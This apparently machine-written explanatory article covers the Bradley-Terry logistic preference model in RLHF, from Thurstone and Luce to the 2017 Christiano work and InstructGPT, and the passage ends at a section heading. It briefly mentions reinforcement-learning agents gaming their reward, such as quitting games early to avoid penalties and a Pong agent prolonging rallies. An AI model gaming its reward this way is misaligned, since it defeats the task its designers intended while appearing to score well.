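# Predicting which of two behaviours a person prefers: the Bradley-Terry model of trajectory segments in RLHF and the alternatives to its logistic link

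## How a difference in reward becomes a probability of choice

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of how those systems behave. In its most common form, a person looks at two short samples of behaviour and picks the better one. From many such picks, a learning algorithm estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the system does. The system then trains to collect as much of that reward as possible. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT, and it is now one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it in the stage that deals mostly with style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

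A reward function gives each sample a number, but a person comparing two samples only picks one of them. Developers therefore need a preference model, which takes the rewards of two samples and gives the probability that a person will choose the first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) describes the Bradley-Terry model as the prevalent choice. This model applies an S-shaped curve, the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), to the difference between the two rewards. It is much older than RLHF, and psychologists and statisticians worked out what it assumes about people decades before anyone used it to train a language model.

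### Rewards, returns and clips

In reinforcement learning, the agent (the system in training) acts in a series of steps. At each step it observes the current state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that depends on the state and the action. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which may involve chance. A complete run of states and actions is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return. Many versions of the sum discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives h steps later by γ^h, for some number γ between 0 and 1, so that it counts for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

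A trajectory segment is a short run of consecutive steps from a trajectory, and its partial return is the sum of the rewards inside it. The people comparing segments usually watch them as video clips. In work on language models, the segment is usually a whole response.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function. This is easy for some games but very hard for tasks such as those of a household robot. Kaufmann and colleagues list cases in which agents earned high reward without doing the task well, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Learning from demonstrations needs no written reward function, but it requires someone who can perform the task well, and people do not always demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

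Developers could also ask people to score each clip. *Human-in-the-loop* (Wang, Xu and Jones, 2025), a paper on designing controllers for systems such as room heating, starts from the observation that people are generally better at comparing two options than at putting an absolute value on one. Unlike a comparison, a score out of ten also requires a scale that each rater applies consistently across clips and that different raters share.

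A single comparison shows which clip a person prefers, but not by how much. If people were perfectly consistent, a large set of comparisons would yield a ranking of the clips and little else. In practice, people contradict themselves and each other. They may favour one clip nine times out of ten in one pair, but only six times out of ten in another, which suggests that the clips in the first pair differ more in reward. Preference models depend on this inconsistency because it provides the unit for measuring differences in reward.

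If clip A has rewards 1, 0, 1 over three steps and clip B has rewards 0, 1, 0, their partial returns without discounting are 2 and 1, a difference of 1. The Bradley-Terry model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731 of being chosen, so it predicts that a person will pick B, the clip with the lower return, about 27% of the time.

### From noise to a curve

One justification for this kind of calculation comes from random utility theory. Suppose that a person who compares two clips responds to a perceived value of each, and that the perceived value is the partial return R plus some random noise n:

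U(A) = R(A) + n(A)

U(B) = R(B) + n(B)

The person picks the clip with the larger perceived value. That is A whenever n(B) − n(A) is smaller than R(A) − R(B), so

P(A over B) = F(R(A) − R(B)),

where F(x) is the probability that the noise difference n(B) − n(A) falls below x. This F is the link function. Anyone who settles on a distribution for the noise has also settled on the curve.

In the framework of *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020), the noise covers variation in one person's perception and thinking as well as differences between people. Both matter in RLHF, where developers usually pool many raters' answers.

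The most familiar assumption is Gaussian noise. The difference between two independent Gaussian variables is also Gaussian, so the link is the cumulative Gaussian curve, which gives a probit model. If the noise on each clip has a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard deviation of √2, and clip A wins with probability 0.760.

The logistic curve comes from the Gumbel distribution (also called the double exponential), for which the probability that n is below x is exp(−exp(−x)). It looks like a bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of the connection and credits the result to Holman and Marley. The proof uses the fact that a Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential one, which behaves like the waiting time for a random event. The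 two clips are then like alarm clocks that ring at random, with average rates of exp(2) = 7.39 for A and exp(1) = 2.72 for B. The clip whose clock rings first has the larger perceived value. The chance that A's clock rings first is its share of the total rate, or 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) = 0.731. Dividing the top and bottom of that fraction by 7.39 gives 1/(1 + exp(−(2 − 1))), which is the logistic function of the difference in returns.

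Most of the gap between 0.760 and 0.731 comes from the amount of noise, not the shape of the curve. A standard Gumbel variable has a variance of π²/6, so the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 1.81, compared with 1.41 in the Gaussian example. A Gaussian curve with the larger spread gives clip A a probability of 0.709. Comparing the two curves therefore requires matching their scales first.

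Gaussian and Gumbel noise each have a psychological story behind them. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh, who treated a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, it is approximately Gaussian. If it is the strongest of them, it is approximately Gumbel for many distributions of the stimuli. It is hard to see how anyone could tell which is true of a person judging two chatbot responses. The Gumbel is probably popular because it is convenient, since it approximates Gaussian noise and leads to a formula that needs no integral.

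*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) returns to the general form. Its reward model learns a probability distribution over the quality of each response, whereas a standard reward model gives one number. The probability that a person prefers one response is the chance that a draw from its distribution exceeds a draw from the other response's distribution. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the difference between the draws follows a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, centred on the difference between two fixed scores. The general version requires an integral with no closed form, so in practice the model uses a short list of ratings and replaces the integral with a sum.

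### Handwriting, chess and the choice axiom

The Gaussian version came first, in 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, he proposed that each specimen sets off a "discriminal process" in the observer, which fluctuates from one occasion to the next. He defined the psychological scale as the spacing of specimens that makes these fluctuations Gaussian, rather than treating the Gaussian shape as a fact about the mind, and argued that experiments could test whether one spacing works for all the specimens at once. In his simplest version, Case V, every specimen fluctuates by the same amount, and the distance between two specimens is √2 times the Gaussian score of the observed proportion. If 76% of judgements favour one specimen,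 the Gaussian score is 0.707 and the distance is 1. This reverses the Gaussian calculation for clips A and B by starting from the proportion and finding the distance.

Thurstone was flexible about the form of the distribution, writing that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried." He was more careful about applying the law to groups, which he thought was safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of the specimens. This is a concern for RLHF because raters may disagree systematically ("Cycles and divided populations: choices that one score cannot express").

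The mathematician Ernst Zermelo reached the other model through chess. Zermelo (1929), in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung*, a paper that many writers date to 1928, estimated players' strengths from tournament results. Each player has a positive strength v, and player A beats player B with probability

v(A)/(v(A) + v(B)).

With v = exp(R), this probability is the logistic function of R(A) − R(B). Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, calls the 1928 paper far ahead of its time and notes that the field was then mostly inactive for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered the model in 1952, and it is now named after them. The Elo ratings that chess players still use are based on a closely related model.

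In the ratio form, multiplying every strength by the same constant changes none of the probabilities, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) points out. This means that adding the same amount to every clip's return doesn't change them either. Comparisons can therefore show that clip A's return is 1 unit higher than clip B's, but not whether either clip is good.

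In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce arrived at the same formula without mentioning noise. His Choice Axiom, which applies to sets of any size, requires that the probability of choosing an option from a large set equal the probability of choosing something from a smaller set within it that contains the option, multiplied by the probability of choosing the option from that smaller set alone. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) gives an equivalent condition: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. If no choice between two options is ever certain, the axiom holds exactly when each option can be given a positive strength so that people choose it with probability equal to its share of the total strength. With two options, that is the Bradley-Terry model. Luce did not think the axiom fitted every choice. Hamilton and colleagues report his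 view that people make complex choices in several stages, and that the outcome probably depends on how they group the options along the way.

### When the noise has to be Gumbel

By the 1960s researchers knew that Gumbel noise produces choices that satisfy Luce's axiom, but they did not know whether any other noise does. Yellott settled this for models with independent, identically distributed noise on each option. The answer depends on how many options people see at a time.

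Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that with two options the link must be logistic, but the noise behind it need not be Gumbel. A 1964 construction by Laha yields other noise distributions whose differences are exactly logistic. The formula for one of them fills at least a page, and Yellott remarks that nobody would be tempted to build a theory of choice on that distribution. With three or more options, and data on the choices from every subset, only Gumbel noise satisfies the axiom.

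Yellott also derived the Gumbel distribution from a weaker and more intuitive condition. Suppose a person may take one drink from a table that holds a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If only the desirability of the drinks matters, replacing each one with k identical copies should not change the probability that the person takes coffee. Among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise have this property for every starting set and every k.

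A theorem that Harald Cramér proved in 1936 implies that if the difference between two independent noise terms is Gaussian, each term is Gaussian too. Data on pairwise choices could therefore show, in principle, that the noise is Gaussian, provided the noise terms are independent.

That proviso is strong. Thurstone gave the example of an observer in a generous mood, who sees more excellence than usual in both specimens. The shared part of the noise cancels when the observer compares them, so it cannot be detected from any choice data. Most RLHF data consist of pairs, so a good fit supports the logistic curve but is very little evidence about the rater's mental process.

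The distinction starts to matter when raters see three or more responses at once. Luce proved that if a person picks the option with the largest perceived value as best and the one with the smallest as worst, the best and worst choices cannot both follow his axiom in the natural way unless all the options are equally good. Yellott attributes this to the asymmetry of the Gumbel distribution, which becomes a different distribution when its sign is flipped. The problem disappears with only two options, because picking the worse clip also identifies the better one.

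### What every link shares, and what only the logistic does

A link function F usually has to be increasing and symmetric. Increasing means that a larger advantage in return makes a clip more likely to win. Symmetric means that F(−x) = 1 − F(x), so if A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats A with probability 0.269. Symmetry implies that F(0) = 1/2, so clips with equal returns split the choices evenly, and it holds whenever the noise on both clips is independent and has the same distribution. Wang and colleagues add the condition that F approaches 0 and 1 at its two ends. Their controller uses the logistic, but their results hold for any link that meets these conditions and is convex to the left of zero.

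Many curves qualify, and one way to tell them apart is by what they predict for a chain of comparisons. Say we add a clip C with rewards 0, 0, 0. If we know how often A beats B and how often B beats C, we can use any link to predict how often A beats C. We convert the two probabilities into differences in return, add the differences, and convert the sum back into a probability.

The logistic is the only link for which the converted quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Log-odds add along the chain, so odds multiply. In the example, the odds of A over B and of B over C are both 2.72 to 1, so the odds of A over C are 2.72 × 2.72 ≈ 7.39 to 1, a probability of 0.881. I. J. Good showed in 1955 that requiring odds to multiply in this way leads to the Bradley-Terry model.

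The following table compares three links' predictions for A against C when the two shorter comparisons have the same probability. The Laplace curve is the link produced by exponential noise.

| Noise on each clip | Link | Both steps at 0.731 | Both steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Logistic | 0.881 | 0.9972 |
| Gaussian | Gaussian | 0.891 | 0.9995 |
| Exponential | Laplace | 0.855 | 0.9950 |

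The predictions are close in the middle of the range. Hamilton and colleagues report that statisticians usually find fitted Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models very similar, and Yellott notes that all three curves fit a large set of comparisons published by Dawkins in 1969 very well. The predictions differ in the tails. When both steps are at 0.95, the logistic predicts that C will beat A about once in 360 comparisons, the Gaussian once in 2,000 and the Laplace once in 200. Distinguishing between these rates would take thousands of judgements of very lopsided pairs, which few people would think to collect.

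Random choices will sometimes form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Because log-odds are additive under the Bradley-Terry model, such a cycle is exactly as likely as its reverse. A population whose choices consistently cycled in one direction would contradict the model, however large the noise.

Hamilton and colleagues collect more than twenty other arguments for the logistic. One is that the model must be Bradley-Terry if each item's total number of wins is to contain all the information in the data about the items' strengths. Another derives the same formula by choosing the probabilities that assume as little as possible (those with maximum entropy) while matching each item's expected wins to its actual wins. These are good reasons for a statistician to like the model, but none of them is evidence about how people judge clips.

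### Three decisions inside one formula

The number 0.731 for clip A depends on three separate decisions, and a developer can change any one of them without touching the others.

One decision is how to score each segment. The example uses the plain sum of rewards, as the 2017 deep-learning version does ("The 2017 model: a logistic function of summed rewards"). With a discount factor of 0.5, clip A would be worth 1.25 and clip B 0.5, and the same logistic curve would give A a probability of 0.679. Instead of summing rewards, the score could measure how good the agent's decisions were, given the situation it was in.

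The modeller must also choose which curve to apply to the difference. If the returns stay at 2 and 1 but the noise on each clip is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the probability of choosing the clip with the higher return is 0.760. Some researchers have used other curves in reward learning ("Gaussian and linear curves in place of the logistic").

The remaining decision is whether to give each segment a single score. Suppose most people prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. With any increasing link that equals one half at zero, A must then score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. This is impossible, so neither a different link of this kind nor a different way of adding up the rewards can represent these preferences.

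## The 2017 model: a logistic function of summed rewards

Most RLHF research builds on the version of the Bradley-Terry model in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short clips to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, without showing the agents the score. Other researchers had learned rewards from comparisons before, but mostly in small problems where they could describe the behaviour with a few hand-written features. The 2017 project used neural networks that learned their own features, and people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments.

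### Three processes running at once

The method maintains a policy and a reward predictor, which gives a number to each observation-action pair. Three processes run in parallel and pass their outputs to one another.

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system cuts pairs of segments out of the resulting trajectories and sends them to a person to compare.
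3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward predictor to fit all the comparisons collected so far.

As the agent's behaviour changes, people see new kinds of clips, and their answers correct the reward predictor where it has gone wrong.

The clips last 1 to 2 seconds, which is 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks, depending on the task, and 25 steps in the Atari games. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. They could choose either clip, call a tie, or click "can't tell". Their instructions were to "select the one in which better things happen", and the Atari raters were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. These instructions encourage people to judge a clip only by what happens inside it, as the preference model assumes they do.

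To choose which pairs to send, the system trained several reward predictors (usually three) on different samples of the data. It then picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most.

### The formula and its loss

Write r̂ for the predicted reward of a single step. The predicted partial return of a clip with k steps is the plain sum

R̂(A) = r̂(A₁) + r̂(A₂) + … + r̂(Aₖ),

and the predicted probability that a person picks clip A is

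P(A over B) = exp(R̂(A)) / (exp(R̂(A)) + exp(R̂(B))).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with summed reward as the score.

The sum has no discount factor. Christiano and colleagues note that this treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip, and that explicit discounting would also have been reasonable. Their agents did discount future rewards during training, by a factor of 0.99 per step in Atari. The mismatch is modest over one clip, because with that factor the last of 25 steps would count 79% as much as the first.

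Each answer goes into a database with a label y, the share of the vote that goes to clip A. A vote for A gives y = 1, a vote for B gives y = 0, and a tie gives y = 1/2. The system discards pairs that the person could not compare. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

−y log P(A over B) − (1 − y) log P(B over A).

In the running example, clip A has rewards 1, 0, 1 and clip B has rewards 0, 1, 0, so P(A over B) is 0.731. The loss is 0.313 for a vote for A, 1.313 for a vote for B, and 0.813, the average of the two, for a tie. The average loss is therefore the same whether one rater judges the clips equal or two raters pick opposite clips, even though only the second case is a disagreement.

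The actual system also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random (see "Allowing for mistakes, steepness and ties"). The derivation below omits this.

### What one label changes

Let D be the difference R̂(A) − R̂(B), and let p be the predicted probability of A, the logistic function of D. The slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p). Differentiating the loss with respect to D gives

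−y(1 − p) + (1 − y)p = p − y,

which is just the prediction minus the label. D includes every step reward in A with a plus sign and every step reward in B with a minus sign. The slope of the loss is therefore p − y for each step reward in A and y − p for each one in B.

Gradient descent moves each number slightly against its slope. Suppose the six step rewards in the example are free numbers and the learning rate is 0.1. If the person picks A, p − y is −0.269, so each reward in A rises by 0.027 and each reward in B falls by the same amount. The table shows the result of each possible answer.

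| Answer | Rewards in clip A | Rewards in clip B | New P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.731 |
| A | 1.027, 0.027, 1.027 | −0.027, 0.973, −0.027 | 0.762 |
| B | 0.927, −0.073, 0.927 | 0.073, 1.073, 0.073 | 0.637 |
| Tie | 0.977, −0.023, 0.977 | 0.023, 1.023, 0.023 | 0.703 |

A vote for B moves the rewards 2.7 times as far as a vote for A, because the model gave that vote a lower probability. In general, a vote's weight is 1 minus the probability the model gave it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit hard-example mining, since votes that the model already predicts with confidence have almost no effect on training.

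The middle step of clip A earned no reward, but a vote for A raises its reward as much as the rewards of the two steps on either side. The label records only which clip the person preferred, not which moment made them prefer it, so the update spreads credit evenly over the whole clip.

Generalisation across clips solves this problem. A real reward predictor is one network that scores every step, so steps that look alike get similar rewards. Suppose there are only two kinds of step, a good one worth 1 and an empty one worth 0. Clip A has two good steps and one empty step, and clip B has one good step and two empty ones. Both clips contain at least one step of each kind, and the updates for those shared steps cancel. A vote for A therefore raises the reward for good steps by 0.027 and lowers the reward for empty steps by the same amount. Over many comparisons, events that appear mainly in winning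 clips gain reward, while events equally common in winning and losing clips do not.

### What the experiments tested

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and on seven Atari games. These tasks have a true reward that the researchers could hide from the agent and use to measure performance. They compared agents trained on human labels with agents trained on the true reward. They also trained agents on synthetic labels, which a program generated by always picking the clip with the higher true reward.

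In the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 labels did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task. On one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant, human labels did clearly better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright. Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suspected this was because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to reward later.

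The Atari results, with 5,500 human labels per game, were more mixed. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. Training on 3,300 synthetic labels matched or nearly matched training on the true score in Pong and BeamRider, but synthetic labels never did so in Breakout or Space Invaders. Agents trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human labels outperformed one trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

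In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function. It landed upright each time after training on 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. Members of the research team supplied the feedback for both. Each benchmark result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences between results with human and synthetic labels mean little.

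The team also removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered:

- **Choosing queries at random.** In some tasks this worked better than choosing the pairs on which the predictors disagreed. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later went back to random selection because disagreement brought no improvement.
- **Using one predictor**, with random queries, in place of several.
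- **Collecting all labels at the start.** This did badly. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.
- **Removing a penalty on large network weights**, which left only dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) to prevent overfitting.
- **Showing single frames in place of clips**, in the robot tasks only. Matching the original results would have taken many more comparisons.
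- **Fitting exact scores in place of comparisons.** Comparisons worked much better in the robot tasks, where the size of the rewards varied widely. Neither was consistently better in Atari.

None of these experiments changed the logistic link or the assumption that 10% of answers are random. They could not have shown much about how well either assumption describes people, because they all used synthetic labels. The program that produced those labels never preferred the clip with the lower return, however small the gap, so its choices followed a sharp step rather than an S-shaped curve. The agents still learned, which is good evidence that the logistic loss is a practical way to train a reward predictor.

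### Longer clips and surer predictions

Because the model sums rewards, its predictions depend on clip length. If each clip in the running example ran through its three steps four times instead of once, the partial returns would be 8 and 4, and the predicted probability of choosing A would rise from 0.731 to 0.982.

| Copies of the pattern | Difference in return | P(A over B) | Weight on a vote for A |
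|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

Clip A is still better than clip B by an average of one third of a point per step, but the prediction becomes more certain because the difference in return grows with the clips' length while the noise stays the same. This would make sense if a person added up the rewards in a clip accurately and then made one error of fixed size.

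Other assumptions are just as plausible. If a person made an independent error on each copy of the pattern, the errors would partly cancel, but their total spread would still double over four copies, giving a probability of about 0.87. If people judged clips by their average quality and made one error of fixed size, the probability would stay at 0.731.

The 2017 experiments don't show which of these is closest to the truth. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more helpful per clip and less helpful per frame, but did not report how often people favoured the better clip at each length. Within each task their clips all had the same length, so the reward predictor could compensate for any effect of length by scaling every reward. The assumption matters when clip lengths vary, or when somebody uses a reward learned from short clips to predict choices between long ones.

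Clip length also affects how much people can tell from a clip. *SP3O* (2026) analyses the trade-off in choosing a length, for a method that trains the policy from segment preferences without a reward model. If people can watch N steps in total, they can compare N/(2L) pairs of clips of length L. With very short clips, people have to guess how well things will go after the clip ends, and may guess wrong. Longer clips reduce the effect of these errors, but they leave fewer comparisons and more variation in the reward within each one. The 2017 team chose the length more informally. They found that people needed a while to understand a short clip, and they tried to use the shortest length beyond which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length.

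### What choice frequencies reveal

If many people compare the same pair, the average of the gradient p − y is zero when p equals the share of votes for A, so that share determines the best-fitting difference in return. If 731 out of 1,000 people pick A, the difference is 1, and if 881 pick A, it is 2. If all 1,000 pick A, no finite difference fits best, because the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

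Most pairs in an RLHF dataset get only one label, so the reward predictor has to estimate how often people would prefer one clip to the other by treating similar clips alike. Without a penalty on large weights, a flexible network could keep increasing the difference in summed reward within each pair. The size of the learned rewards therefore depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on people's choices. Christiano and colleagues adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

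They then rescaled the learned rewards to a standard deviation of 1 in the robot tasks and 0.05 in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues used the same formula on nine Atari games and also rescaled to 0.05, noting that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the scale of rewards. Rescaling discards the overall unit but keeps the ratios between differences in reward. The agent needs those ratios to decide, for example, whether a likely small gain is worth a small chance of a large loss.

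To test how well the method recovers rewards, Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The points would lie on a straight line if the learned reward were perfect apart from its zero point and unit. In Enduro, both human and synthetic labels gave a good match, especially over long stretches. In Q\*bert, the reward learned from human labels missed small differences over short stretches, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but matched the true reward well over long ones. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from human labels failed, partly because the human rater penalised deaths, which the game's score does not.

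In theory, unlimited data can do much better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that noisy logistic choices between fragments of trajectories determine the reward of every transition that can happen. Noiseless choices reveal less, because they give only the order of the returns. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that if people compare complete sequences of states and can see everything relevant, their choice probabilities determine every return up to one shared constant, which is enough to determine the optimal policy.

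### Three ways to miss the right policy

These guarantees need conditions that a real project may not meet. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) calls a preference model identifiable if unlimited labels on every pair of segments of a given length would lead to a reward function with the right optimal policies. The paper proves that the summed-reward model can be unidentifiable in three situations.

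If a person always prefers the clip with the higher return, a learner may be unable to work out the best action from their labels, however many it has. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one with an even chance of winning or losing, where a loss is worth −10. If a win is worth 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and the agent should take it. If a win is worth 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average and the agent should play safe. In both cases the person ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so the labels are identical and the learner can't distinguish the two cases.

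The same problem can arise in a deterministic environment. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step with a reward of −4, or take a two-step detour. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −1 (−2 in total) and worse if each has a reward of −3 (−6 in total). In both cases, a person who compares one-step clips and never errs will rank a detour step above the direct one, because the clips are too short to show the total reward.

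When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy. For example, a robot might lose 1 point for every step it takes to reach a goal, which ends the episode. Adding 2 points to every step turns the penalty into a reward of 1, so the best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. But in a comparison between two three-step clips, both returns rise by 6 and the difference stays the same. The labels therefore contain no information about the constant, even if people make mistakes at exactly the rate the model predicts.

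Knox and colleagues report that this problem caused catastrophically poor performance in their grid-world experiments until they added a workaround. The 2017 team avoided it by making every episode run for a fixed length, but their stated reason was that an early ending, such as when a robot falls over, gives the agent a hint about the task. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. Comparing clips of different lengths would also reveal the constant, because it would add more to the longer clip's total.

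**Clips have only one step and the discount factor is unknown.** A discount factor changes only the rewards that come after the first step, so one-step clips give no information about it. Suppose one action earns 5 points now and another earns 10 points three steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 7.3 points and the agent should wait, but with a factor of 0.5 it is worth 1.25 and the agent should take the 5 points. The proofs of the positive results assume that the learner already knows the discount factor.

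Knox and colleagues use these results to argue for a different score, based on how far a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones ("Judging decisions by regret instead of summed reward").

Noise removes the failure in the risky-action example, but only in principle. According to the logistic model, people pick the safe outcome about once in 8,100 comparisons if a win is worth 9 and once in 59,900 if it is worth 11. In 50,000 comparisons, we would expect about six such choices in the first case and fewer than one in the second. If we concluded that a win is worth 9 when we saw three or more, and 11 otherwise, we would be right about 95% of the time in either case. At four seconds per answer, collecting the data would take about 56 hours.

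The difficulty comes from asking about such a lopsided pair. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, note that each comparison provides at most one bit of information. When a win is worth 9, an answer to this question provides less than 0.002 bits on average. If people could instead compare the win with another outcome worth exactly 10, they would pick the win with probability 0.269 if it is worth 9 and 0.731 if it is worth 11. A majority vote over 11 labels would then distinguish the two values with the same 95% reliability. However, establishing that the other outcome is worth 10 would first take a chain of closer comparisons. A dataset of mostly obvious choices can give the order of the outcomes very accurately and still provide almost no information about their relative sizes. The flattening of the logistic curve at its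 ends also raises the amount of data that theoretical guarantees require ("Gaussian and linear curves in place of the logistic").

### Whole responses as single steps

Two years later, several of the same researchers applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They showed people four continuations of a passage and asked them to pick the best. The reward model took the passage and one complete continuation as input and produced a single number r. The predicted probability of each choice was exp(r) for that continuation divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. With 5,000 choices, they trained a model to write in a vividly descriptive style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 86% of the time.

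There was no longer any sum over steps in the preference model. The language model still produced its text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but the reward model scored only the finished text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to pairs and trained on comparisons of whole summaries. For a post x, a preferred summary y₁ and a rejected summary y₂, the loss was

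−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function. This is the 2017 loss with one score in place of each partial return. The reward arrived only at the end of the summary, and the team set the discount factor to 1, so the summary's return was simply its score.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, kept this loss but collected the data differently. Labellers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When the team shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs. The team avoided this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses.

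Labellers in that project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had been equally hard, each labeller would have picked the more popular response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.6. Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that many comparisons fell in the middle of the curve, where different links make similar predictions.

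Treating the response as one step changes which of the earlier problems matter. A long response no longer gets a more extreme score just because it has more steps, although the reward model can still learn to favour length if people do. The unknown constant is harmless when every episode is one response with one reward, because it shifts all episodes equally. The InstructGPT team shifted their scores so that responses written by labellers averaged zero. Knox and colleagues point out that language-model training uses one-step segments, so developers cannot infer a discount factor from the comparisons and have to choose one themselves.

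The size of reward differences still matters because developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward during training, and this penalty grows as the model moves away from its reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. A reward difference of 2 justifies a larger move than a difference of 1, so any error in converting choice frequencies into rewards also changes the balance between reward and penalty.

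In 2026 the logistic model is still the default for text. In the November 2026 version of his book, Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry model the most common kind of reward model. In practice it is a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into a score. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bradley-Terry as widely used for modelling preferences between answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the standard procedure as fitting a random utility model by maximum likelihood, usually with the logistic curve.

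Research on robots and other control problems also still uses the sum of rewards. *UBP2* (2026) and *PrefO2O* (2026) add up predicted rewards over a segment and apply the Bradley-Terry formula, much as the 2017 team did. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) calls this approach common for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, and Zhou and Biyik describe the Bradley-Terry likelihood as typical.

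*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses the same curve to learn a world model instead of a reward. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. The rater picks the more physically realistic of two segments, and the formula replaces summed reward with the sum of the log-probabilities that the world model gives to each transition. In tests with simulated raters, this basic version needed about a million labels to become roughly as accurate as a model trained directly on 1,000 recorded transitions.

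## Allowing for mistakes, steepness and ties

The logistic curve leaves almost no room for error when two clips' returns differ greatly. If clip A's return is 8 points above clip B's, the model predicts that people will choose B about once in 3,000 comparisons. People click the wrong button or lose concentration far more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. They reasoned that human raters have a constant chance of making an error, however large the difference in reward.

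This share of random answers is the lapse rate. Half of the random answers go to each clip, so the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 0.9 × σ(D) + 0.05,

where D is the difference in partial return and σ is the logistic function. In the running example (rewards 1, 0, 1 against 0, 1, 0), D is 1 and the probability of choosing A falls from 0.731 to 0.708. If each clip runs through its pattern four times, D is 4 and the probability falls from 0.982 to 0.934. However large D becomes, the prediction never passes 0.95.

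### What one wrong label can do

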